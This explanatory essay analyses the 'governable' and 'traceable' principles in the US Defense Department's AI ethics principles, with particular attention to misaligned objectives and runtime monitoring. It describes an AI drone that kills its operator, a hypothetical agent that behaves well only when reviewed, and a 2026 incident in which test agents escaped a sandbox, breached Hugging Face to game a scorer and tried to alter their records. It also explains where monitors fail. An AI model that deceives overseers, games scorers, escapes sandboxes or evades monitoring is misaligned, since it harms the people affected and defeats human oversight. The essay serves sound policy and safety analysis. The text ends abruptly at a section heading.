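# The "Governable" and "Traceable" Principles in the Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethics Principles

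## The five principles and where they came from

The US Department of Defense has committed to five ethical principles for how it builds, buys and uses artificial intelligence (AI): responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020 on the advice of an outside board, and the department has based its later guidance on the subject on them.

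Under the traceable principle, the people who work with an AI system should understand it and be able to audit how it was built. Under the governable principle, the system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department should be able to stop it or switch it off when it shows unintended behavior.

### The board and its study

The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the principles, is a federal advisory committee whose members come from industry, universities and think tanks. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it at the time. Its report, *AI Principles*, states that the members do not speak for the Department of Defense and that the department alone decides what to do with their advice.

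The Defense Innovation Board received the assignment in July 2018, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The department's 2018 AI strategy named leadership in "military ethics and AI safety" as one of its five pillars and promised a set of guiding principles. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress also required a senior official to help develop ethical and legal policies for military AI, and the board described its work as supporting that mandate.

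Over the next 15 months the Defense Innovation Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with experts. The board said the roundtable participants included winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. An informal working group of department officials, with representatives of partner countries, met in parallel. The board also tested the draft on realistic cases in a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses in a plan. In all, it heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments.

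The Defense Innovation Board thought that existing law already covered most of the ethical questions, because the Constitution, the statutes that govern the armed forces and the law of war apply to a weapon whether or not it contains AI. But it argued that AI raises some problems that older technology does not, and described them in a longer supporting document to its *AI Principles*. Standard testing methods work poorly on systems that learn from data, and worse on systems that keep learning after the military has fielded them. AI can also make mistakes that a small child would not. Image-recognition software has confused a turtle with a rifle, and its makers may be unable to say exactly why.

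The members described the principles as "designed neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". They conceded that no organization using AI had solved the problems the principles raise, so they worded the draft as a goal for the department to set itself.

On 31 October 2019 the board met in public at Georgetown University and unanimously approved the draft, which came with twelve recommendations for carrying it out. The board wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that then coordinated the department's AI work, to sort military uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risk. It also asked for better ways of testing AI and research into why complicated models produce the results they do.

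### What Esper adopted

Esper accepted all five headings and changed some of the wording beneath them. The paperwork carries two dates. A later department memorandum puts the adoption on Friday 21 February 2020; the public announcement, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, followed on Monday the 24th, which is the date that most accounts use. In substance the adopted principles are these:

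- Responsible: department personnel use appropriate judgment and care with AI, and they remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use it.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
- Traceable: the department develops and deploys AI in such a way that the relevant personnel properly understand it, with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that they can audit.
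- Reliable: every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: the department engineers AI to do its intended job while being able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and keeps the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show "unintended behavior".

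The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States had approved those principles in May 2019.

All five principles apply to both combat and non-combat systems, as Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, told reporters on 24 February, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). News coverage focused more on combat. The Associated Press's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that the Pentagon was adopting the principles as it prepared to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield. Much military AI is more mundane, and the board's own examples included software that predicts when equipment will need repair, software that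 helps decide promotions, and tools for logistics, health care and fraud detection.

The board also distinguished AI from autonomy. Some weapons that contain no AI can select and attack targets without further human input. A separate directive, 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons regardless of their software. The principles cover AI in any role, so the governable principle applies to a program that ranks candidates for promotion as well as to a drone's targeting software.

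### From the principles to "Responsible AI"

The one-sentence principles give engineers very little to act on, and over the following years the department issued a series of documents meant to provide more guidance. On 26 May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a memorandum, Department of Defense (2021), that reaffirmed the principles for AI "of any scale" and set out six "foundational tenets" for applying them. The tenets cover governance, the trust of the troops who use the systems, the process of developing and buying AI, the formal requirements for new systems, cooperation with allies, industry and universities, and staff training. The department came to call the whole effort "Responsible AI". When it publicized the memorandum, it described itself as the first military in the world to have adopted ethical principles for AI.

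Of the six tenets, the one on trust is closest to the governable principle. In it, Hicks called for a testing framework that would include real-time monitoring, confidence measures for an algorithm's output, and user feedback.

Hicks also ordered a working council to turn the tenets into a plan with actions, metrics and timelines within 150 days, by October 2021. She signed the finished plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, about eight months after the deadline, as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in its *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). The Pathway breaks the tenets down into "lines of effort" and assigns each to particular offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 64 of them in its October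 2026 review of the program, *Artificial Intelligence*.

The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and took over responsibility for AI policy across the department, including the ethical principles. It leads the work centrally, while the military services and defense agencies do most of the implementation and find the people and money for it. At first the head of the office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. According to GAO, the department moved the office down one level in August 2025, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

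In November 2023 the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary collection of questions, risk guides and software tools. It extended the earlier guidance to individual projects, for managers who want to know what "governable" requires of a system they are building or buying.

CDAO officials told GAO that, as of February 2026, the Defense Department had reported 378 uses of AI. The best known is Maven, which began in 2017 and picks out objects in imagery and video for analysts to examine. The uses GAO examined also included "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions.

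### How a machine-learning system gets its objective

Whether the principles work depends partly on how modern AI comes to behave as it does. The governable principle relies on distinguishing what a system's makers intended from what they did not. Ordinary software reflects its makers' intentions fairly directly, because a programmer writes the rules the computer follows. If the program does something odd, someone can look for the faulty line.

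In machine learning, by contrast, developers start with a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. They then choose a training signal, which is a score that a computer can calculate for whatever the model produces. For software that labels photographs, the score might be the share of pictures on which the model's label matches one that a person supplied. For a system that steers a simulated vehicle, it might be points for reaching a destination, minus a penalty for fuel use. A training program runs the model on a very large number of cases and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises the score, until the developers stop and keep the result.

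Developers don't program the objective directly into such a system. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and saying that the system "has a goal" means only that its behavior reliably tends toward some outcome under varied conditions, without implying wishes or awareness. That outcome can differ from the one the developers intended in two ways.

One problem is that the score is a poor stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose they want scheduling software to keep a fleet of aircraft safe to fly, and they score it by the share of aircraft the maintenance log lists as ready. Thorough inspections find faults, and aircraft with known faults are not listed as ready, so software that learns to put off inspections will do well in training. It could become extremely good at this without malfunctioning.

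The other can arise even with a well-chosen score, because the score measures behavior only on the training cases. Two models may behave identically on all of those cases while following patterns that diverge when conditions change, and the developers cannot tell from the score which model they have. More varied training cases and tests narrow the possibilities, but no one can test every situation a system might meet in an open and changing environment. The board similarly conceded that it might be impossible to adequately test large combinations of AI systems.

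The Defense Innovation Board came across several kinds of problems in its study, and the differences matter for what the department promised. Software that mistakes a turtle for a rifle is malfunctioning, because it fails at the job it was built to do. Amazon's experimental recruiting model, which the company abandoned, was biased. Amazon had trained it on ten years of job applications, most of them from men, and the model favored men, apparently because of that history. The inspection-dodging scheduler has a misaligned objective, meaning that it competently pursues a goal other than the one people wanted.

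The board discussed the first two kinds at length, and bias has a principle of its own. The third gets little more than a phrase in the supporting document. In a passage on testing, the members listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the things that might go wrong with systems that make predictions. That was in 2019, when few of the department's systems did more than classify, predict or recommend. The wording of the adopted principles has not changed since, but they now also cover software that acts. The department has promised that its people will understand these systems, that the systems will be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that it can switch them off. It is unclear whether those promises apply to a system with the wrong goal, or only to one that breaks or is unfair.

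## Whether "unintended behavior" includes a misaligned objective

The governable principle doesn't mention a system's goal. Whether it applies to a system that pursues the wrong goal depends on how much "unintended behavior" covers. Between them, the board and the department rewrote the sentence twice before it was final.

### Three versions of the sentence

The Defense Innovation Board amended its draft at a public meeting in October 2019 before voting on it. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), an article for the Arms Control Association, quoted the earlier draft's clause on stopping systems and paraphrased the rest. The board published the amended wording in its report, and the Defense Department reworded it again before adopting it.

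| | First draft | Amended text, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a system must be able to detect and avoid | unintended harm and disruption | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what stops a system | not stated | "human or automated" | not stated |
| Which deployed systems | those showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | those showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | those showing "unintended behavior" |

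The move from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" widens the principle. The Defense Innovation Board had already read "harm" broadly. A footnote in its supporting document explains that the word could also mean damage to the department's technical infrastructure, its communications, or its ability to run operations and make decisions. That reading still required something to be worse off, and the adopted wording does not. If logistics software starts routing every shipment through one depot without anyone having chosen this, that is an unintended consequence even when all the shipments arrive on time. But the clause no longer separates side effects that matter from those that don't. Every tool has some unplanned effects, a few of them welcome, and no engineer can build a system that avoids them all.

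In its main report, the Defense Innovation Board treated unintended consequences as a concern common to all engineering. It compared AI with the bridges and buildings that people put up before civil engineering was a discipline, which led to many accidents. Anyone who reads the adopted text in that spirit will think of accidents, so the new phrase may be applied more narrowly even though its literal meaning is wider.

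The phrase "human or automated" stayed in the principle for less than four months. At the October meeting, Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, asked for an explicit statement that a person can deactivate any of the department's AI systems. Eric Schmidt then proposed wording that allowed for either a person or an automatic system, according to Defense Daily (2019). Removing the phrase changed less than it might seem, because it didn't guarantee human control. The "or" would have let the department rely on an automatic cutoff alone. The edit affects who can stop a system and leaves the behaviors covered by the principle unchanged.

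"Escalatory" behavior makes a confrontation more dangerous, for instance when two sides' automated systems react to each other faster than commanders can follow. Klare explained that arms control advocates cared about the governable principle above all because it affects commanders' ability to prevent unintended escalation, especially in a nuclear crisis. Deleting the word doesn't change the clause's literal scope, since "escalatory or other behavior" already covered all behavior. But lawyers sometimes read general words that follow a specific example as limited to things of the same kind, and Klare's own summary of the amended clause mentions only systems that show escalatory behavior. The deletion rules out that narrower reading, but the principle no longer names the danger that most worried its outside critics.

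The department also changed the board's "should" to "will", which turns a recommendation into a commitment. In every version, the clause on stopping systems covers only "deployed" systems that "demonstrate" the unwanted behavior.

### Four example systems

Four illustrations show how differently a system can go wrong. None is an account of a real program.

The target recognizer malfunctions because it does its job of telling vehicles apart badly. Developers trained it on pictures of vehicles in clear weather, and in snow it mistakes supply trucks for missile launchers. It is also operating outside its domain of use, the tasks and conditions for which its developers designed and tested it.

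The promotion model ranks officers by how closely their records resemble those of people whom earlier selection panels promoted. Those panels were prejudiced, so the model marks down the same groups they did. The Defense Innovation Board warned that promotion software trained on biased records could hurt the service members it was supposed to help.

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London a story about a drone whose misaligned objective becomes obvious once it acts. The drone hunts for surface-to-air missile sites and earns points for each one it destroys, while a human operator gives or withholds permission to fire. Refusals reduce the points the drone can earn, so it kills the operator. When its trainers penalize that, it destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's refusals. Many news outlets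 reported the story as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force said that it had run no such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any actual drone behaves, but it clearly shows how a system can score well while failing everyone who built it.

Suppose a planning agent with a concealed misaligned objective draws up supply schedules for a region and issues the orders itself. During trials, logistics staff review every schedule, and the agent produces what they want. Once it is in use and nobody checks each order, it holds back stock in depots so that its delivery forecasts always come true, and units in the field run short. Its training rewarded schedules that reviewers approved, so it could earn the reward either by always planning well or by planning well only when there were signs of a reviewer.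 It could have learned the second behavior without anything like a wish to deceive.

One way to tell a malfunction from a misaligned objective is to ask what would happen if the system became more skilled. A more skilled recognizer would read vehicles correctly in snow, while a more skilled drone would be better at getting rid of its operator. By this test the promotion model resembles the drone more than the recognizer, because a more accurate predictor of past panels' decisions would reproduce their prejudice more closely. Its developers scored it on agreement with old decisions, which was a poor stand-in for merit, and the designers in Hamilton's imagined scenario made a similar mistake. The boundary between bias and a misaligned objective is therefore blurry. Bias still deserves its own label because an auditor can calculate it as a pattern across groups, whereas no single statistic reveals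 an objective.

### The argument from the wording

The case that the governable principle covers misaligned objectives can be put in three lines:

1. The principle covers all behavior that the department did not intend.
2. The department does not intend behavior that comes from a misaligned objective.
3. So the principle covers that behavior.

The claim that the principle covers all unintended behavior is well supported. The adopted text does not limit the causes of that behavior, and neither did the people closest to it when they described the principle. Michael McQuade, the board member who led the project, told reporters that the department needs a method to detect when a system is doing something "it was not intended to do" and to deactivate it, as Defense Daily reported. When the department adopted the principles, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence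 Center, said there "has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems showing unintended behavior, according to the Associated Press.

Some readers have replaced "unintended" with "unexpected", which has a different meaning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, described the governable principle as a call for fail-safes when a system acts unexpectedly. But unexpected behavior can be welcome. The Defense Innovation Board noted that decision-support software can recommend effective courses of action that look unorthodox to people, and that an unpredictable system may have an advantage over an adversary. Unintended behavior can also be predictable. Anyone who knew about the prejudice in the old promotion records could have foreseen the promotion model's bias. If "unintended" meant "unexpected", the principle would apply to a surprising maneuver that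 worked well and exclude a bias that everyone foresaw.

A misaligned system's behavior is unintended only where it departs from what people want, and much of it is exactly what they want. The drone destroys missile sites that the operator has approved, and the planning agent produces excellent schedules during its trials. The claim that the department does not intend misaligned behavior therefore needs to be qualified, even though it looks true by definition.

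An AI system's maker and its user may also want different things. A company might train a logistics agent to favor the company's own warehouses, and the agent would then behave as its maker intended. But the principle is the department's promise about its own systems, so the department's intention is the natural one to count, and by that standard the agent's behavior would be unintended.

With the repair, the argument works for the drone, because an attack on its operator is unintended behavior that occurs while the drone is in use. The result is weaker for the planning agent. The principle applies to behavior and consequences, and nothing is wrong with the agent's behavior during the trials. The problem is what the agent would do under other conditions, which it has not yet shown anyone. The clause on stopping systems therefore starts to apply only when stock begins to pile up in the depots.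 A promise to check what systems are disposed to do before the department fields them would cover the agent from the start, but the governable principle doesn't explicitly include one.

### "Intended" as the written specification

A contractor could reply that "intended" has a settled meaning in defense engineering, which is whatever the requirements document specifies. The Defense Innovation Board's glossary lends this reading some support by defining test and evaluation as comparing a system with its requirements and specifications. CNAS also summarized the separate "reliable" principle as meaning that a system should do "what it has been programmed to do" within its domain. If the scoring rule is the only written statement of the drone's purpose, the drone met its specification, because it earned points for destroying targets and the rule did not require it to spare the operator.

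That defense works only if designers intend everything their specification fails to forbid, including the operator's death, which the scoring rule does not ask for. If a pump met its required flow rate but poisoned the water supply, nobody would say the engineers intended the poisoning just because the specification never mentioned it. The adopted sentence also calls for AI that fulfills its intended functions while being able to avoid unintended consequences, which assumes that a system can do its job and still produce results nobody intended.

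A real program would also have written requirements in addition to a score. The requirements for an armed drone would surely say that it fires only with permission, so Hamilton's drone would violate its specification even while earning a full score in training. That answers the contractor in this case, but only because someone thought to include that requirement. In the second half of Hamilton's story, the trainers add a rule against killing the operator, and the drone attacks the tower instead. Each such rule prevents one behavior, and no document can list everything that people would want a weapon to leave alone.

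The discussion that led to the amended text also counts against the contractor. Hillis told the board that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", and that their behavior can get "out of sync with the intent and goals of the designer", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. A system that finds a way around a rule may well be following its exact wording. Reading "intended" as "specified" would exclude the behavior that Hillis called one of the most dangerous aspects of these systems. His remarks can't settle what the adopted text means, because he was one member speaking in a meeting and the department later dropped the words that came out of that exchange. But they show that the board heard the problem described as a gap between rules and purposes.

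The glossary in the board's supporting document also contains an answer. It defines verification as checking a system against its specification, and validation as checking whether the system meets the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. The drone might pass verification against a careless specification, but it could hardly pass validation, because no sponsor needs a drone that kills its crew. Defense testers therefore already work with a standard based on what people need, separate from the written specification.

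The contractor's objection therefore fails as a reading of the principle. It has more force in practice, because somebody has to turn "unintended" into things that a machine or a tester can check. Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the board, told reporters that an off switch could work as it does in ordinary computing, where a separate piece of hardware prevents the software from ever doing certain things. Someone has to list those things. "Never fire on your own operator" would be on anyone's list by now, but a rule protecting the communications tower might not be. The planning agent's habit of holding back stock would be even harder to write as a prohibition, since keeping reserves in a depot is often good planning.

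### Naming a behavior and finding it

Even if the principle covers every kind of misaligned behavior, a skeptic can ask what the department gains, because covering a behavior does nothing to reveal it. The four examples differ greatly in how easy the behavior is to detect. Someone can catch the recognizer by comparing its labels with the actual vehicles, and the promotion model by comparing its rankings across groups. The drone's behavior is obvious when it happens, but by then it may have killed someone. The planning agent's trials contain nothing to find, and once it is in use, each of its orders may look sensible on its own.

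This is true, but it doesn't weaken the argument from the wording. A law against smuggling applies even to smugglers whom customs officers never catch. The skeptic does show that the wording does not protect anyone by itself.

But unlike a law against smuggling, the governable principle requires an ability. The department has committed itself to AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". If nobody can detect the consequences of a concealed objective in a given system, that system falls short of the principle as soon as the department fields it, even if it never misbehaves. On this reading, the skeptic has found a requirement in the principle. The Defense Innovation Board came close to this view at the end of its discussion of governability. It argued that operators and users should understand the possible consequences of deploying a system to its full extent, and that the department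 should not use the system if such deployment could lead to unintended harmful outcomes.

Taken literally, that would rule out almost any capable learned system, since a good training score does not exclude a concealed objective. The department probably did not mean to bar all of them. The board's discussion suggests a looser standard. It called for "reasonable measures" that vary with the system and its domain of use, and a footnote adds that a system's ability to recognize when it has left its domain matters less in low-risk, mature applications. By that standard, the maker of an agent that orders printer paper would need to give very little proof about the agent's goals, while the maker of an agent that moves ammunition would need to give a lot. The principle gives no scale for the cases in between, so the people running each project have to decide.

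### What the board had in mind

In a footnote to the governable principle in the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board considered requiring that people always be able to disable an AI system completely. It decided against this because the department already uses some non-AI weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI might constrain the department. The Board also called worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" "not unreasonable", and gave them as a reason for the way its members framed the principle. This suggests that the principle isn't limited to breakdowns.

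Disobedience and a misaligned objective overlap but are different. Hamilton's drone disobeys, since the operator says no and it acts to get past the refusal. The planning agent never ignores an order. It carries out its standing task in a way that serves something else, so a commander watching for insubordination would see none. The footnote also describes systems that learn and evolve, which fits the board's concern about software that keeps learning in the field, but the planning agent had its pattern from the start and doesn't change after its trials.

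The board's remark about "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" comes closer to describing a misaligned objective. (In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, a value function estimates how much future reward to expect from a given situation.) But the remark comes under the reliable principle and concerns software whose predictions may have no right answer to check against. The board's remedy is to set specific, objective criteria for judging performance. Such criteria would help with the recognizer, but they could cause the problem with the drone, because a count of destroyed targets is specific and objective.

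The same pattern appears in the document's citations. Under the traceable principle, the board cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that became a standard introduction to the subject. The paper discusses several ways a badly chosen objective leads a system astray, including cases where the system earns its reward by means that defeat the reward's purpose. The board's footnote, however, cites it for another topic, distributional shift, the problems that arise when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. Under the governable principle, the board cites a 2018 article by the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a guide to unsolved safety problems. One of the article's three categories is specification, meaning whether a system's behavior matches what its operators really want. The board's members plainly knew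 of research on wrong objectives but made little use of it in explaining what "governable" means.

Most of that explanation is about failure. The board opens by predicting that AI systems will fail to achieve their stated function, sometimes in surprising ways, and asks the department to limit the harm that a "faulty or failing" system can do. It recommends cataloging the ways a system might fail, and its examples are attacks by an adversary, influences that the designers left out of their model, a system's ability to modify itself, and mistakes in how people and machines work together. Only self-modification comes close to a change of goal. The board calls it crucial that systems remain governable when they move outside their domain of use, and wants them to recognize when they have left it and either ask a person for guidance or halt.

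That advice suits the target recognizer well. Snow is outside its domain, and a recognizer that detected the unfamiliar conditions could stop and call for help. The advice helps much less against a misaligned objective, because neither the drone nor the planning agent needs to leave its domain to do damage. The drone is hunting missile sites, as its designers planned, when it fires on the operator. The planning agent is scheduling supplies in the region it was built for, so a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar conditions would not stop it.

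## The ability to detect unintended consequences

Someone or something has to detect a system's misbehavior before anyone can stop the system for it. Testing reveals some problems before the department fields a system. Runtime monitoring, which checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions during use, has to find the rest.

Monitoring requires a statement of the intended behavior precise enough to compare with what the system does, a measurable signal that changes when the system departs from that behavior, and a person or mechanism that acts on the signal. For a fuel pump, these are a range of acceptable flow, a flow meter, and an engineer or an automatic valve. They are harder to provide for software that plans deliveries, because nobody can write down every acceptable schedule, and the clearest sign of a bad one may be that a unit has already run out of fuel.

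### What a monitor can check

One approach is to monitor the system's inputs. Developers summarize the training data, such as the brightness, color and texture of photographs, and the monitor flags any new input that lies too far from the summary. A flag suggests that the system is outside its domain of use, and it can come before the system processes the input. It doesn't show that the system's answer is wrong, since a model may handle unfamiliar inputs well. The monitor can also miss an input that causes an error if the input looks ordinary in every respect the developers measured. The Defense Innovation Board warned that, as more components learn from data, it may become harder to estimate when a system is outside its domain or failing. The confidence measures that Hicks asked for in her 2021 memorandum provide another signal, but a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer about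 a picture unlike anything in its training data.

A monitor can also check what the system tries to do, comparing each proposed action with a list of forbidden actions or a numerical limit and blocking violations. The Defense Innovation Board pointed to the stock market, where "circuit breakers" halt trading when prices hit thresholds preset by regulators. For the department, it suggested caps on the types or amounts of force a system may use, separation between AI systems in cyber operations, and layers of authorization. The board proposed these measures to prevent unintended escalation, but a limit works the same way whatever causes the behavior. It would block a strike on a hospital whether the software had misread a map or had learned to maximize a poorly chosen score. Listing every forbidden action in advance is a problem, and the limit also has to run somewhere the system can't alter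 or bypass.

When nobody can write such a list, developers can run a reference system alongside the new one and flag the cases where the two disagree. The reference might be an older program, a physics calculation, or a person who redoes a sample of the work. This method depends on the two making different mistakes. When the new system is better than the reference, many of the flagged cases will be improvements, not errors.

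Finally, people or software can review a system's logs, the records of what it did. This is slow because it happens after the fact, but it can reveal patterns that no single decision shows. The logs of AI agents often include a "chain of thought", the text that a model writes as it works through a task. There is usually too much of this text for people to read, so developers have other models search it for signs of trouble. A reviewer who relies on the chain of thought assumes that the log is accurate and that the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent's actions.

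### Why most alarms can be false

How far anyone can trust a monitor's alarms depends on how rare the problem is as well as how accurate the monitor is. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 5 of which depart from what its users intended, and a monitor catches 99% of these deviations but wrongly flags 1% of normal decisions. It would raise about 105 alarms, of which only about 5 would be correct.

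| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deviations | about 5 | about 0 | 5 |
| Normal decisions | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 105 | about 9,895 | 10,000 |

So only about one alarm in 21 is real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 17 hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed twenty in a row may not check the next one carefully. If the monitor stopped the system automatically instead, it would interrupt about 100 sound decisions to prevent 5 bad ones. Those interruptions might be acceptable for software that orders spare parts, but not for a defense against incoming missiles.

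Reducing false flags would help far more than catching more of the real deviations, since the monitor already catches nearly all of them. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal decisions instead of 1%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and one alarm in three would be real. A second check on every flagged case could do even better if it didn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

Doing the same calculation with odds makes it easier to see how much evidence an alarm provides. Before any alarm, the odds that a given decision is a real deviation are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. An alarm is 99 times as likely for a real deviation as for a normal decision (99% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 20. This multiplier, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence.

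A monitor's alarm can have a likelihood ratio of 1 for a concealed misaligned objective. While staff are reviewing its schedules, the planning agent from the previous section issues the same orders as a good planner would. If the monitor flags 1% of a good planner's orders, it also flags 1% of the agent's, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that the agent has a concealed objective. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred before the trials should still put it there after an alarm, or after a thousand trials without one. Trials without an alarm do count against other faults, such as plain incompetence, so they give staff good reason to trust the agent more in general, but not to think a concealed objective is less likely.

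This kind of concealment works only if the agent's situation differs between trials and ordinary use, and the agent's behavior depends on the difference. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, and took fewer covert actions when they did. The finding doesn't show that any of those models had a lasting hidden goal.

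One countermeasure is to keep reviewing decisions after the trials without revealing to the system which ones a person will check. Suppose reviewers examine a random 5% of the planning agent's orders and the agent issues 40 bad ones. The chance that none of the 40 is in the sample is about 13%, and reviewers may still fail to recognize the bad orders they do examine.

### What monitoring would catch in the four example systems

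The target recognizer is the easiest case. A check on its inputs should flag snowy pictures before the recognizer's labels reach anyone, if the developers' summary of the training pictures captures the difference between clear weather and snow. The check would not catch mistakes in clear weather, which can be found only by comparing the labels with the actual vehicles.

An input check would not catch the promotion model's bias, because the officers' records look like the ones in its training data. A reference model trained on the same old decisions would have the same bias, so its rankings would be similar. Comparing the promotion model's rankings across groups would reveal a gap between them after one round of promotions, or before the first round if someone ran the model on past candidates. The reviewers must choose the right groups and know who belongs to them. They also need independent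 evidence of merit, since a gap alone doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

A limit that blocks fire on friendly positions would stop the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story before it killed anyone, provided that the limit sits in hardware the software can't control and its designers remembered to cover the communications tower. The blocked attempt would also be strong evidence that the drone is misaligned. Suppose a sound drone would try to fire on its own operator once in a million decisions and a misaligned drone once in a hundred. A single attempt would then multiply the odds that the drone is misaligned by 10,000. Limits on actions that a sound system has almost no reason to take therefore avoid most of the false-alarm problem.

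Whether anyone notices the planning agent's hoarding depends on what they monitor. If they check only whether its forecasts come true, which is a natural way to monitor a planner, the agent would look excellent. Comparing the stock in the depots with the shortages that units report would expose the hoarding, provided the reports come directly from the units and not through the agent. A simpler planning program that estimates how much each depot should hold might also expose it. Either method would probably take weeks, because someone has to distinguish hoarding from sensible reserves, and units would be running short in the meantime.

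### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by running them as agents in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, according to its technical report.

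There had been warning signs for weeks. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work in isolation left notes for each other. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal software service, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

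The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm that led to the discovery on 19 July. Investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The signals mostly worked, but on 27 June the weak point was deciding how to respond to one. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July.

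The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract to it.) Many of the agents had test tasks that could not be completed as designed. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions. In both accounts the agents' objective was misaligned, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and the agents competently pursued a passing score by other means.

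The conclusion about motive is tentative. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze and relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. They mistakenly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a success achieved by improper means, so they looked for ways to change the record. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, and the investigators did not set out to verify OpenAI's report.

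OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers, and the agents wrote explicitly about the deception in their chains of thought. The case is somewhat encouraging for log review, since anyone who had read the reasoning at the time could have learned of the plan. An agent that concealed its objective and wrote nothing incriminating in its reasoning would have been harder to catch.

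OpenAI has since extended its automatic review of chains of thought to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by treating an unresolved alert as real. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The monitor's value also depends on how often it flags harmless work, because the pause rule will be hard to keep if most alerts are false.

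OpenAI's report also describes how hard it is to specify the intended behavior. Developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, so ingenuity is hard to distinguish from cheating during training. In several cases, training rewarded agents that cheated, and cheating became more common. If developers penalize whatever a monitor flags, the agent may stop cheating, or it may cheat in ways the monitor doesn't flag. Developers can avoid this problem by never using the monitor as a training signal.

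### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

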